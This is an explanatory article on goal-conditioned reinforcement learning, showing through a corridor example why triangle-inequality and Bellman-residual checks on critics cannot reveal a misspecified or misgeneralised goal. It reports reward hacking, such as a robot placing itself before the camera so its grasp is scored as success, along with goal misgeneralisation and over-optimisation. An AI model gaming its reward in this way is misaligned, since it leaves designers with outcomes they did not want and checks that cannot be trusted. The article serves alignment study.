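# Why internal-consistency checks on value functions cannot detect a misspecified goal

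## Critics, goals and the checks run on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Many agents have one part that chooses actions and a second learned part, called a value function or critic, that estimates how much reward lies ahead from any given situation. A critic can misestimate that reward, and engineers look for this fault by testing whether its estimates are consistent with one another and with the training data. These tests do not detect a different fault, in which the critic is perfectly accurate about a reward that nobody wanted.

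### A corridor with a coin in it

The example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. An agent stands in one of them, a coin lies in cell 4, and the instruction is "reach the coin", which here means stopping on the coin's cell. The *state* is the agent's cell and the coin's cell at a given moment. An *action* is a step to the cell on the left or right. After every action the environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. In the corridor, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the coin. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Rewards add up over a run, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away has weight γ^k, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The corridor uses γ = 1, so the total is minus the number of steps.

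The value of a state s under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows that policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ]

Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. With the coin in cell 4, the best policy walks right, so cell 1 has a value of −3. Stepping right from cell 1 also has a Q-value of −3, while stepping left has −5, because the agent takes one step to reach cell 0 and then four more to reach the coin. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy does not need to plan, because taking the highest-scoring action in each state is the best policy. The agent therefore pursues whatever goal the critic contains.

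Reward and value are easy to confuse. Each step from cells 1, 2 and 3 carries the same penalty, yet the cells have different values because value is a forecast of future reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which people rate states by how promising they are and a learning algorithm treats those ratings as reward. The learned reward function then rewards intermediate states as if they were the goal. In the paper's constructed example, even slightly confusing the two can cause severe misalignment.

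The critic is a learned estimate of V or Q, usually a neural network. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a common arrangement in which a second network, the actor, picks actions and the critic scores them. For each recorded step, training moves the critic's score towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), which is the reward received on that step plus the critic's discounted score for the next state s′ and the action a′ that the actor would choose there. Training then shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly. Only r carries any information about what the designers want, because the rest of the target comes from the critic itself.

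### Goals as inputs

Researchers often give an agent its goal as an extra input, so that the same agent can pursue different goals. The critic of such a goal-conditioned agent is a function V(s, g) that scores a state s with respect to a goal g. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who credit the approach to 2015 work by Schaul and colleagues, give every goal g a test f_g that returns 1 for states that count as success and 0 for all others. The agent earns −1 at each step for which the test returns 0. For a robot arm pushing a box, the test returns 1 when the box lies within a fixed tolerance of the target position.

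*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines a goal as the combination of a vector that the policy or critic receives as input, a reward function over states, and a continuation function that fixes the timescale. The input that names the goal is therefore separate from the function that determines whether the agent has achieved it. They must be connected by a *goal interpretation*, a programmed or learned mapping from a goal description to the states that count as success.

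Sometimes the mapping is trivial. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) uses states of the environment as goals, so success means being in the goal state, and V(s, g) is the negated cost of getting there. "Coin" is not a state, so a person or a training process has to determine which cells it refers to.

A wrong mapping can affect a lot of data. Hindsight experience replay, the technique that gives the 2017 paper its title, stores a run that missed its goal again under a different goal, such as one that the final state satisfies. The success test f_g supplies the new rewards, so if the test is wrong, it mislabels the replayed experience as well as the original runs.

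### Where the goal can go wrong

Most surveys divide the problem in two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user supplies is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates incorrect specifications from those that leave too much open. The boundary is not quite settled, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes many cases of misspecification to under-specification and notes that both failures can occur in one system. For goal-conditioned agents, it helps to treat goal interpretation as a third, separate source of failure.

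The reward as written can be wrong, but not every discrepancy with the intended goal matters. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a cleaning robot that earns 1 for each room it cleans. If the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, the owner's values and the robot's reward never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, they can. The robot's reward favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), while the owner prefers the kitchen alone (3 against 2.5). If a weak battery leaves only those two plans, the robot picks the wrong one. Here, a *misspecified goal* means a reward or goal interpretation that differs from the intended goal in a way that changes which behaviour is best.

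The goal interpretation can be wrong even when the reward formula is fine. "Minus one per step until success" is a sensible rule for a robot arm moving a box, but a success test that checks only the box's position will also accept a box that arrives upside down. When the success test is a trained model, such as a classifier run on camera images, its mistakes are harder to list in advance.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training reward is always correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term only when a system in a new situation still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent that gets stuck or flails about does not qualify. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a forum post in an introductory series on alignment, explains how this can happen in critics. Training rewards a critic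 only for predicting reward, and several functions may predict it about equally well. The network will more likely settle on the one that is simplest for it to learn, which may not be the one a person would find simplest.

An error in interpreting the goal and an error in generalising it can look alike from outside, since an agent that generalises badly also ends up with a wrong mapping from "coin" to cells. They differ in whether the labelling rule is right. If the programmed mapping was wrong, it produced wrong labels in training, or would have if the relevant case had come up. In goal misgeneralisation, the labelling rule is right and only the trained network is wrong.

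*Reward over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy reward so far that the intended outcome stops improving or gets worse. It concerns how strongly a system optimises, whereas the three errors above concern where the goal went wrong. Skalse and colleagues describe how the true reward typically rises with the proxy at first, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. This is a familiar result of training longer on a badly written reward. It can also happen with a learned goal interpretation, because a strong optimiser will find the states that the success model wrongly accepts. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it should have grasped, which the reward model wrongly accepted as success. Goal misgeneralisation fits this pattern less well, because the reward was correct and earning more of it in training also serves the intended goal. The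 harm comes later, when the critic becomes the proxy and the agent pursues high scores from it in situations where those scores no longer match the reward.

### The coin moves

The coin was in cell 4 throughout the corridor agent's training and is now in cell 2. This set-up is a simplified version of the experiment with the game CoinRun that Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran on trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The corridor agent's critic has learned to score "coin" as though it meant "cell 4", so moving the coin changes none of the critic's values.

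| Agent's cell | 0 | 1 | 2 (coin) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic, V(s, "coin") | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Intended values | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Agent's choice | right | right | right | right | stop |
| Intended choice | right | right | stop | left | left |

The agent starts in cell 0 and can only move right, to cell 1. Each step adds −1 to the total. From cell 1, a step left leads to a cell with value −4, for a total of −5, and a step right leads to a cell with value −2, for a total of −3. The agent steps right into cell 2, where the coin is. Its critic gives this cell a value of −2, meaning that two steps remain. Left totals −4 and right totals −2, so the agent continues to cell 3, where the totals are −3 and −1, and then to cell 4, where the critic's value is 0 and the agent stops. It has taken four steps when two would have been enough, and the coin is still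 in cell 2.

This agent behaves exactly as a correct one would until it leaves cell 2. Both tables give cell 3 a value of −1, so comparing the learned and intended values there would reveal no error, even though the best move is left under one table and right under the other. In the remaining four cells, the learned value is off by 2.

We cannot tell from the critic's row how it came about. The same five numbers would result if a programmer wrote the reward as "−1 per step until the agent is in cell 4", or wrote the reward correctly but used a lookup table that sends the word "coin" to cell 4. They would also result if a team made neither mistake and rewarded the agent only for the coin, but never happened to move the coin during training.

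### Two questions about one critic

Whether a critic is accurate about the reward it was trained on is a separate question from whether that reward is the intended one. A critic is accurate about a stated reward if its *value error*, the gap between its estimate and the true value under that reward, is small. Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, draws the same distinction for a hypothetical brain-like AI. He uses "inner alignment" for a learned value function that agrees with the eventual reward, and "outer alignment" for a reward that agrees with what the designers want. He considers Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure of something differs from optimising the thing itself, a problem for both.

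For the corridor critic, the answers depend on its history. If the programmer wrote "cell 4" into the reward or the lookup table, the critic's value error is zero in every cell wherever the coin lies, and the whole fault falls under the second question. If the reward was correct but the coin never moved during training, the fault falls under the first question, but the value error is still zero in every situation in the training data and appears only when the coin is somewhere else. In both cases, an engineer who has the critic and its training data would find zero value error.

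That engineer's tools are *internal checks*, meaning any tests computed only from the critic, the policy, the recorded transitions, and the reward or goal labels already used in training. Three kinds are common.

- The triangle inequality test looks for cases where the critic makes a direct trip costlier than the same trip by way of some third place.
- The Bellman residual test measures the gap between the critic's value for a state and the value implied by the next reward plus the critic's value for the next state.
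- Ensemble disagreement is the spread of the scores that several separately trained critics give to the same input.

The definition excludes one simple remedy, which is to run the correct reward function in the new corridor and see where the costs stop. They would stop at cell 2, contradicting the critic's forecast and revealing the error. The definition excludes this observation because it is a new label for a situation that training never covered, and therefore new evidence about the goal. The remedy also helps only if the team's reward was right to begin with. If the reward itself specifies cell 4, the costs stop there even when the coin is in cell 2, and the run confirms the critic's prediction.

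## The triangle inequality test

A goal-conditioned critic scores many pairs of states and goals, so an engineer can compare its scores with one another without knowing the right answer to any of them. Costs are easier to read than values here. Let d(s, g) = −V(s, g) be the cost that the critic predicts for getting from state s to goal g, which in the corridor is a number of steps. The triangle inequality test takes a start s, a waypoint w and a goal g, and checks that

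d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

If a critic estimates 1 step from cell 0 to cell 1, 3 steps from cell 1 to cell 4, and 7 steps from cell 0 directly to cell 4, at least one of those estimates is wrong.

### Why the cheapest routes obey it

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a short proof for environments without randomness, with d(x, y) defined as the fewest actions that lead from x to y. Joining a shortest action sequence from s to w with a shortest one from w to g gives a sequence from s to g with d(s, w) + d(w, g) actions. The shortest sequence from s to g cannot be longer than this, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). If either leg is impossible, its distance is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.

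This argument does not require the distance from one state to another to equal the distance back. A function that is never negative, gives every state a distance of 0 from itself and obeys the triangle inequality is a *quasimetric*. An ordinary distance must also be symmetric. Some definitions of a quasimetric, such as the one in *Quasimetric embeddings and their applications* (2016), also require the distance between two different states to be above 0. This difference matters later for a critic that ignores part of the state.

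Asymmetry matters in practice. Wang and colleagues tested their method on MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. When they replaced the quasimetric with a symmetric distance, the score for reaching nine assorted states fell from about 86 to 73.

### Counting violations

The size of a violation is max(0, d(s, g) − d(s, w) − d(w, g)), which is 3 in the example above. An engineer samples many triples and reports the share that violate the inequality, or the average size. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, used a discounted version as a training penalty:

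average of max(0, γ^(d(x,y) + d(y,z)) − γ^d(x,z))²

Because of the discount, violations over long distances barely affect the test result. With γ = 0.9, a direct distance of 10 steps against a detour of 7 adds about 0.017. A direct distance of 103 steps against a detour of 100 is also wrong by three steps, but adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

A similar problem affects critics trained with discounted rewards. At −1 per step, a goal k steps away has a value of −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), which can never fall below −10 when γ = 0.9. Suppose a critic puts two legs at 30 steps each and the direct trip at 100. In steps this is a violation of 40. In discounted costs, the legs come to about 9.6 each and the direct trip to about 10, so the critic passes. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns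 discounted values back into steps:

d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ

They used it to examine a critic on near-optimal runs of 250 to 2,000 steps. The critic was accurate close to the goal, but farther away it often gave a later state on the route a higher cost than an earlier one. The triangle inequality test can miss this kind of error. If the agent can return from the later state to the earlier one in 25 steps, the critic can score the earlier state at 500 and the later one at 510 without violating the inequality, since 510 is less than 25 + 500. The test can therefore miss errors about the stated reward even when that reward specifies the right goal.

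### Networks that pass before training

An ordinary neural network that takes two states and outputs a number need not obey the triangle inequality. Wang and Isola had proved in other work that such networks can violate it arbitrarily badly. The usual remedy is to split the critic into a learned encoder f, which turns each state into a list of numbers, and a formula that measures the distance between two lists and is always a quasimetric.

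The metric residual network, from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, adds a symmetric part and a one-way part:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + maxᵢ max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y))

Both φ and h are networks that training can shape freely. The first term is a straight-line distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. In the second term, the drop in hᵢ from x to z equals the drop from x to y plus the drop from y to z. If negative drops are replaced with 0, the total over the two legs is at least as large as the direct drop. This still holds when the largest drop is taken on each leg separately, so the second term obeys the inequality too.

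Wang and Isola proposed interval quasimetric embeddings, which compute distances from the lengths of intervals on a line. The encoder gives each state a table of numbers. Each position in a row where the goal's number exceeds the start's contributes the interval between them, and the row's distance is the total length these intervals cover, counting overlaps once. If the start's row is (0, 2) and the goal's is (3, 1), the only interval runs from 0 to 3, so the distance is 3. In the other direction, it runs from 1 to 2, so the distance is 1. Going through a waypoint cannot shorten the distance, because any point between the start's number and the goal's is either below the waypoint's number, where the first leg covers it, or above it, where the second leg does. The full formula combines the rows by adding their lengths or by mixing the largest with the average.

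A correctly built network of either kind passes the test with random weights. *NFTR* (Bao, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which relies on a metric residual network, notes that the inequality holds "regardless of training". But Wang and Isola found that the metric residual network as first described can break the quasimetric rules and needs a small fix. The guarantee also covers only the encoded points. Liu and colleagues encode the goal together with the agent's current state, so one goal can become different points depending on that state. The inequality between points then no longer guarantees that the inequality holds between states.

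These formulas are also flexible enough to fit any quasimetric closely. For a finite set of states, one version of the interval formula can reproduce any quasimetric exactly. The proof encodes each state as a list of its distances to every state, then recovers d(x, y) as the largest value of d(x, z) − d(y, z) over all z. This works whether or not the distances are right for the designers' purposes.

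Building the triangle inequality into a model improves accuracy. Wang and Isola trained models to predict the number of clicks between pages in a web graph with 685,230 pages. The mean squared error on discounted distances was 0.0011 with interval embeddings, which have the inequality built in, 0.0031 with the best unconstrained network, and 0.0028 with the same kind of network trained with the triangle penalty.

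### Quasimetric reinforcement learning

The inequality only relates distances to one another. To get the actual costs of an environment, Wang and colleagues combined a quasimetric network with a training objective that has two parts:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over sampled states and goals, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ the cost of the step, for every recorded step from s to s′.

In the corridor, the recorded steps cap the distance between neighbouring cells at 1. The triangle inequality then caps the distance from cell 0 to cell 4 at 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Maximisation raises the distance to that cap, so the critic learns 4. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get.

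Their recovery theorem shows that the learned distance equals the true optimal cost for almost every sampled pair if the environment is deterministic, the sampled states and goals cover enough of the environment, and the optimiser can search over all quasimetrics. A second version applies to real networks. If the learned distances exceed the caps by at most a small ε, then with high probability they are no more than √ε below (1 + ε) times the true cost.

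These results concern the costs between individual states, so a goal that covers several states needs extra information. Wang and colleagues add an artificial point for the goal and, whenever a recorded step ends in a state that counts as success, a transition from that state to the artificial point. Their MountainCar data contained 199,888 ordinary transitions and 240 added ones. The critic learns which states count as the top of the hill only from the added transitions. If a programmer had attached them to states at the foot of the hill instead, the theorem would still apply, and the critic would learn the optimal cost of getting there.

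### Every quasimetric is correct for some task

Optimal costs always form a quasimetric. Wang and colleagues also proved the converse, that every quasimetric on a set of states is the optimal cost function of some decision process on those states. They call this value-quasimetric equivalence.

Given any quasimetric d, the proof constructs a process in which an agent can jump from any state to any other, and the jump from x to y has length d(x, y). By the triangle inequality, no chain of jumps is shorter than the direct one. The shortest distance from x to y is therefore d(x, y), so a critic that outputs d is perfectly accurate in this process. *Quasimetric embeddings and their applications* states the same fact in terms of graphs, that finite quasimetric spaces are precisely the shortest-path distances of finite directed graphs.

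Passing the test on every triple, together with the basic rules for a quasimetric, therefore shows that the critic is right about some task, but not necessarily the intended one. The imaginary world may have little in common with the real environment, where nobody can jump from cell 0 to cell 4. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) notes that the architecture does not specify which moves are possible or which paths are blocked. That information has to come from constraints learned from recorded motion. Enough of these constraints can determine the costs between states, but not which of those states "coin" refers to.

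The test can't be applied to a critic with a single fixed goal g, because it requires the cost from s to w and such a critic only gives costs to g. Wang and colleagues note that any function from states to numbers is the optimal value function of some decision process. One such process gives each state a single action, which ends the run with a reward equal to the number the function assigns to that state.

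The test applies to the corridor critic if the critic also accepts cells as goals. Suppose its costs for those goals are correct, so that d(s, w) is the number of steps from s to w. With the coin in cell 2, the critic's costs for "coin" from cells 0 to 4 are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the intended costs are 2, 1, 0, 1, 2. Both rows pass for all 25 combinations of start and waypoint. Any row of non-negative costs passes as long as neighbouring cells differ by at most 1. That includes the row for a coin in any cell and the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which counts the agent as successful in every cell.

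### An encoder that drops the box

The corridor critic attached the instruction to the wrong cell. A critic can also lose track of part of the situation, and here too the inequality survives. Let d be any quasimetric and e any encoder, however bad, and define d′(x, y) = d(e(x), e(y)). Then for any three states

d′(x, z) = d(e(x), e(z)) ≤ d(e(x), e(y)) + d(e(y), e(z)) = d′(x, y) + d′(y, z).

The middle step applies the triangle inequality for d to the points e(x), e(y) and e(z). The proof holds for any e, even one that merges states or discards information. d′(x, x) = 0 because e(x) is at distance 0 from itself.

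Suppose the corridor contains a box instead of the coin. A state is a pair (agent cell, box cell), and the goal is (4, 4), with both in the last cell. The agent can carry the box, and lifting it takes no steps. Suppose also that the encoder keeps the agent's cell but drops the box's. In state (4, 0), the agent is in cell 4 and the box is still in cell 0. The critic compares cell 4 with cell 4 and outputs a distance of 0, so the agent stops. The true distance is 8 steps, four to reach the box and four to carry it back. The critic still satisfies the triangle inequality on all 15,625 ordered triples of the 25 states.

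A stricter definition, which Bao and colleagues also use, requires a positive distance between different states, so it rules out the 0 between (4, 0) and (4, 4). Comparing the critic with observed costs can also reveal the error, but only if someone chains the recorded steps into whole trips and finds that the shortest one from (4, 0) to (4, 4) takes 8 steps. Single steps don't reveal it, because each moves the agent by one cell, with or without the box, and the critic correctly gives it a cost of 1. Training with the quasimetric objective also works against the collapse, because an encoder that keeps the box allows larger distances.

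These remedies work only if the log includes the box's position. If it contains only the agent's position, (4, 0) and (4, 4) are the same entry, and a distance of 0 between them is correct.

Merging states is sometimes correct. Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose goal is to reach a certain velocity, so only the velocity part of its state counts. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) also includes in its general set-up a function that maps each state to the goal it represents. If the instruction for the corridor had been "go to the last cell", dropping the box would have been right and the strict test would have raised a false alarm. Whether the box matters depends on what the designers want, and no set of distances contains that information.

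Suppose the critic has all 25 states and every distance between them right. The instruction is "put the box away", and the owner wants the box in cell 4. If the goal interpretation maps the phrase to (0, 0), the agent will carry the box to cell 0 by the shortest route. The critic still passes the strict test because it has no zero where there should be a positive distance, and all its distances match the record.

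### Correct critics that fail

The test can also reject accurate critics. The proof that costs obey the inequality used the lowest-cost routes, but many training methods estimate the cost under the agent's current policy, which may be far from optimal. Wang and colleagues show that such costs need not form a quasimetric, using three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move on. In a counterexample of this kind, the policy moves from state 1 to state 2 when the goal is state 2, and from state 2 to state 3 when the goal is state 3, but stays in state 1 when the goal is state 3. The two legs cost 1 each and the direct trip has infinite cost, so a critic that estimates the policy's costs perfectly fails the test.

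Valieva and Banerjee (2024), in *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, reply that this policy is too extreme to occur in real training. They prove that the inequality holds for what they call progressive policies. Their condition amounts to requiring that the policy's value fall short of the optimum everywhere, by an amount that varies by no more than a factor of two. This is fairly restrictive, since it excludes a policy that acts perfectly next to the goal and clumsily elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also have some evidence that the problem is real. Their combination of quasimetric networks with a standard method that estimates the current policy's values was among the worst performers on simulated robot-arm tasks.

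Extra rewards are another source of false alarms. The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it doesn't change until the agent arrives. Engineers often add a bonus for each step that seems to bring the agent closer, based on a rough estimate of the remaining cost. In the standard form of this technique, called potential-based shaping, the bonuses do not change which route is best. Without discounting, the bonuses over a whole trip sum to the estimate at the start, so the critic learns the true cost minus that estimate. Valieva and Banerjee argue that the triangle inequality still holds as long as the estimate is never too high.

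That condition seems too weak. In an L-shaped hallway where the start is 3 steps from the corner and the goal is 4 steps beyond it, straight-line distance is never too high an estimate. Subtracting the estimate from the true cost leaves 0 from start to corner (3 − 3), 0 from corner to goal (4 − 4), and 2 from start to goal (7 − 5). A correct critic therefore fails the test, because its direct cost of 2 is higher than the total of 0 through the corner. The proof appears to go wrong where it joins the two legs, because it counts bonuses for approaching the waypoint as bonuses for approaching the final goal. In the experiments, dense rewards improved learning in 4 of the 12 benchmark tasks and harmed it in none. Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in the journal version, *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, present the general claim that such rewards never slow learning as a conjecture.

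Liu and colleagues point out a smaller exception. In many benchmarks, the run continues after the agent reaches the goal, and the agent still receives a penalty for each step it spends elsewhere. If it cannot stay at the goal, the correct total penalty from the goal to itself is above 0, which breaks the rule that d(x, x) = 0 even though the triangle inequality holds.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses the inequality as a training aid, mainly because it allows *stitching*, which means working out the length of a long trip from short recorded pieces that no single run joined. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extended this to data from poor policies and to environments with randomness, which the recovery theorem of Wang and colleagues does not cover.

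Bao and colleagues use the slack in the inequality, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g), to choose intermediate targets. They are concerned about data in which an agent got somewhere by luck, for instance through a teleporter with a random exit. A large slack means the intermediate target is a detour according to the learned distances, so training gives it less weight. Bao and colleagues do not require those distances to be accurate. In their experiments, most of the improvement came from another part of the method.

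*Mollified Value Learning* (Viswanath, Lu and colleagues, 2026) enforces the inequality more loosely, by penalising violations averaged over random points near each state. The penalty was tested with three ways of representing states, and it raised the average success rate across 15 navigation and manipulation tasks from 44% to 45%, from 45% to 53% and from 49% to 55%. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that one family of quasimetric methods can be sensitive to "misspecification of the quasimetric prior", which means a wrong assumption about the shape of the value function rather than a wrong goal.

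Having the right structure does not even guarantee competence. In *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran six standard methods on 18 datasets from OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching agents. Quasimetric reinforcement learning succeeded in 76% and 78% of attempts on the two maze datasets. Its success rate rounded to 0% on all eight puzzle datasets, where pressing one button also toggles its neighbours, and it averaged 12% over all 18 datasets. The policies trained from the critics may have caused some of this failure. For the puzzles, Quan and colleagues scored states with a critic that has no built-in geometry, because the number of presses still needed does not track distance in the learned representation.

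## The Bellman residual test

The triangle inequality test can't distinguish one goal from another because it uses no rewards. The Bellman residual test does use them, so it could reveal a wrong goal as a mismatch between the critic's values and the rewards, but only if the rewards in the calculation are the intended ones.

### What the test compares

For a critic Q and a fixed policy, the *Bellman residual* at state s and action a is

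ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E averages over anything random. The test for a critic of the best policy uses the highest score available in s′ instead of Q(s′, a′). Suppose a critic gives a score of 7 to a step that earns 1 and leads to a state with a score of 5. With γ = 0.9, the implied value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the residual is 1.5.

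A log contains single outcomes, not averages. The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, is the same difference for one recorded transition:

δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))

The TD error, averaged over all possible outcomes, equals the residual. The two are identical when neither the environment nor the policy is random.

The critic is also trained to match r + γQ(s′, a′), so running the test on the training data largely repeats the calculation that produced the critic. A residual of 0 for every state and action guarantees that the critic's values are exactly right for the reward r in the formula, but the residual can be 0 even if a programmer put the wrong reward there.

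Engineers also choose how to compute the next state's value. *CODS* (2026), a method that uses residuals to select training data, has a separate residual formula for each of three training algorithms. One formula adds noise to the next action and takes the lower of two critics' scores, while another uses a separately learned value for the next state. The same transition can therefore have different residuals, so a residual is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

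### The corridor under two rewards

The corridor critic learned to treat "coin" as "cell 4", and the coin is now in cell 2. Each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 1, and a run ends on success, so a success cell has an implied value of 0. The implied value of any other cell is −1 plus the critic's value for its higher-valued neighbour.

| Agent's cell | 0 | 1 | 2 (coin) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
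| Learned critic | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Implied value, success means cell 4 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implied value, coin sensor | −4 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose first that the reward code defines success as being in cell 4. In cell 2, the better neighbour is cell 3, with a value of −1, so the implied value is −2, which matches the critic's value. The values also match in the other cells, so every residual is 0.

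If a working coin sensor supplies the reward, the residual has a size of 2 in both cell 2 and cell 4. In cell 2, the sensor detects the coin and the run ends, so the implied value is 0, but the critic's value is −2. In cell 4, the sensor detects nothing and the run continues. The only possible step is left to cell 3, so the implied value is −1 − 1 = −2, but the critic's value is 0.

The critic and the equation are the same in both cases. The only addition is a measurement of the coin's position, taken after it moved.

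Even with the sensor, the residuals understate how far the error spreads. The critic's value is off by 2 in four cells, but only two of them have a nonzero residual. In cells 0 and 1, the critic's value and the implied value are both too low by 2, so the errors cancel and the residual is zero.

### A reward for every critic

The "cell 4" reward is not a special case. For any critic Q at all, define the reward

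R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

and substitute it into the residual:

Q(s, a) − (R(s, a) + γE[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]) = 0

This holds for every state and action, even if Q is a network with random weights. Suppose γ = 0.9 and, in cell 1 of the corridor, a network gives stepping left a score of 7 and stepping right a score of 2. Its highest score is 5 in cell 0 and 4 in cell 2. The formula gives a reward of 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 for the step left and 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6 for the step right. With these rewards, both scores have a residual of 0.

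When γ is below 1, the Bellman equation for a bounded reward has only one bounded solution. The critic passes the test under R, so Q contains exactly the values of the best policy for R. Only the reward is invented here. The agent moves as it does in the real corridor, whereas the proof that every quasimetric is correct for some task relied on an imaginary world in which the agent could jump between any two states.

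Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used a version of this formula to learn from expert demonstrations. In their setting the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the actions a′. The approximation is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, as Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. With two actions, that bound is about 0.69.

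Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one. *SequenceMatch* (2023) proves the same for models that generate a sequence one item at a time. Requiring a residual of 0 therefore can't rule out any critic unless the reward is specified separately.

Garg and colleagues learned a Q-function from an expert's behaviour, computed the reward it implied, and found that this reward correlated highly with the environment's actual reward. They could check this because their benchmarks had known rewards.

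### When rewards must take a certain form

The construction works only if the reward can be set separately for every state and action. Otherwise, the Bellman equation can rule out some critics even when the goal is unspecified.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a forum post, illustrates this with a game. A player holds a number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, using one of four operations each time. Only the final number scores points. From 23, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. In a correct table of values, the entry for 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the entries for those four numbers at turn 6. This rule doesn't depend on how the game scores the final numbers, because the scores enter only at the last turn. A table that breaks the rule is therefore wrong for every possible scoring, but one that obeys it is right only for the scoring in its last column, which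 may not be the intended one.

A comment under the post shows that if the game can also award points along the way, the test no longer rules out any table. For any given table, one can work backwards from the last turn to find points that fit it.

The corridor's reward also has a restricted form, −1 per step until success. The row −4, −1, −3, −1, 0 does not fit any set of success cells. Only cell 4 has a value of 0, so only cell 4 can be a success cell, and then cell 1 should be −3, not −1. But five cells allow 31 non-empty sets of success cells, and each set has its own row of values with residuals of 0. The test can establish that a critic's values fit one of these 31 goals, but an engineer needs to know what "coin" refers to in order to tell whether that goal is the intended one.

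### Two parts of the error

The critic's total error against the intended goal splits into two parts. Let Q_train be the best policy's values under the training reward, and Q_intended its counterpart under the intended reward. Then

Q − Q_intended = (Q − Q_train) + (Q_train − Q_intended)

Residuals limit the first part. Let e be the size of the largest residual under the training reward, over all states and actions, and let D be the size of the largest value error. The value error at any point is the residual there plus the discounted error in the next state's value. The discounted error is at most γD, so D ≤ e + γD, which rearranges to

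D ≤ e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, if residuals are at most 0.5 everywhere, every value is within 5 of the correct value for the reward used in training.

The second part depends only on the two rewards and on how the environment works, not on Q, so a bigger network, longer training or a lower residual does not change it. If the rewards differ by at most d per step, the gap between their values is at most d / (1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a difference of 0.1 per step can add up to 10. Computing the actual gap requires the intended reward.

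In the corridor, the total errors from cell 0 to cell 4 are −2, −2, −2, 0 and 2. If the programmer wrote "cell 4" into the reward, these errors all belong to the second part. If the reward was correct but the coin never moved in training, they all belong to the first part, and the residual bound covers them. However, an engineer can use the bound only if they can compute residuals with the coin in cell 2.

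A large gap between the two rewards' values isn't necessarily harmful, since doubling every reward doubles every value and leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

### Small residuals and large errors

Even when nobody disputes the reward, a low Bellman residual is a weaker guarantee of an accurate value function than it appears. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studied critics of a fixed policy and found that their residuals indicated little about their accuracy.

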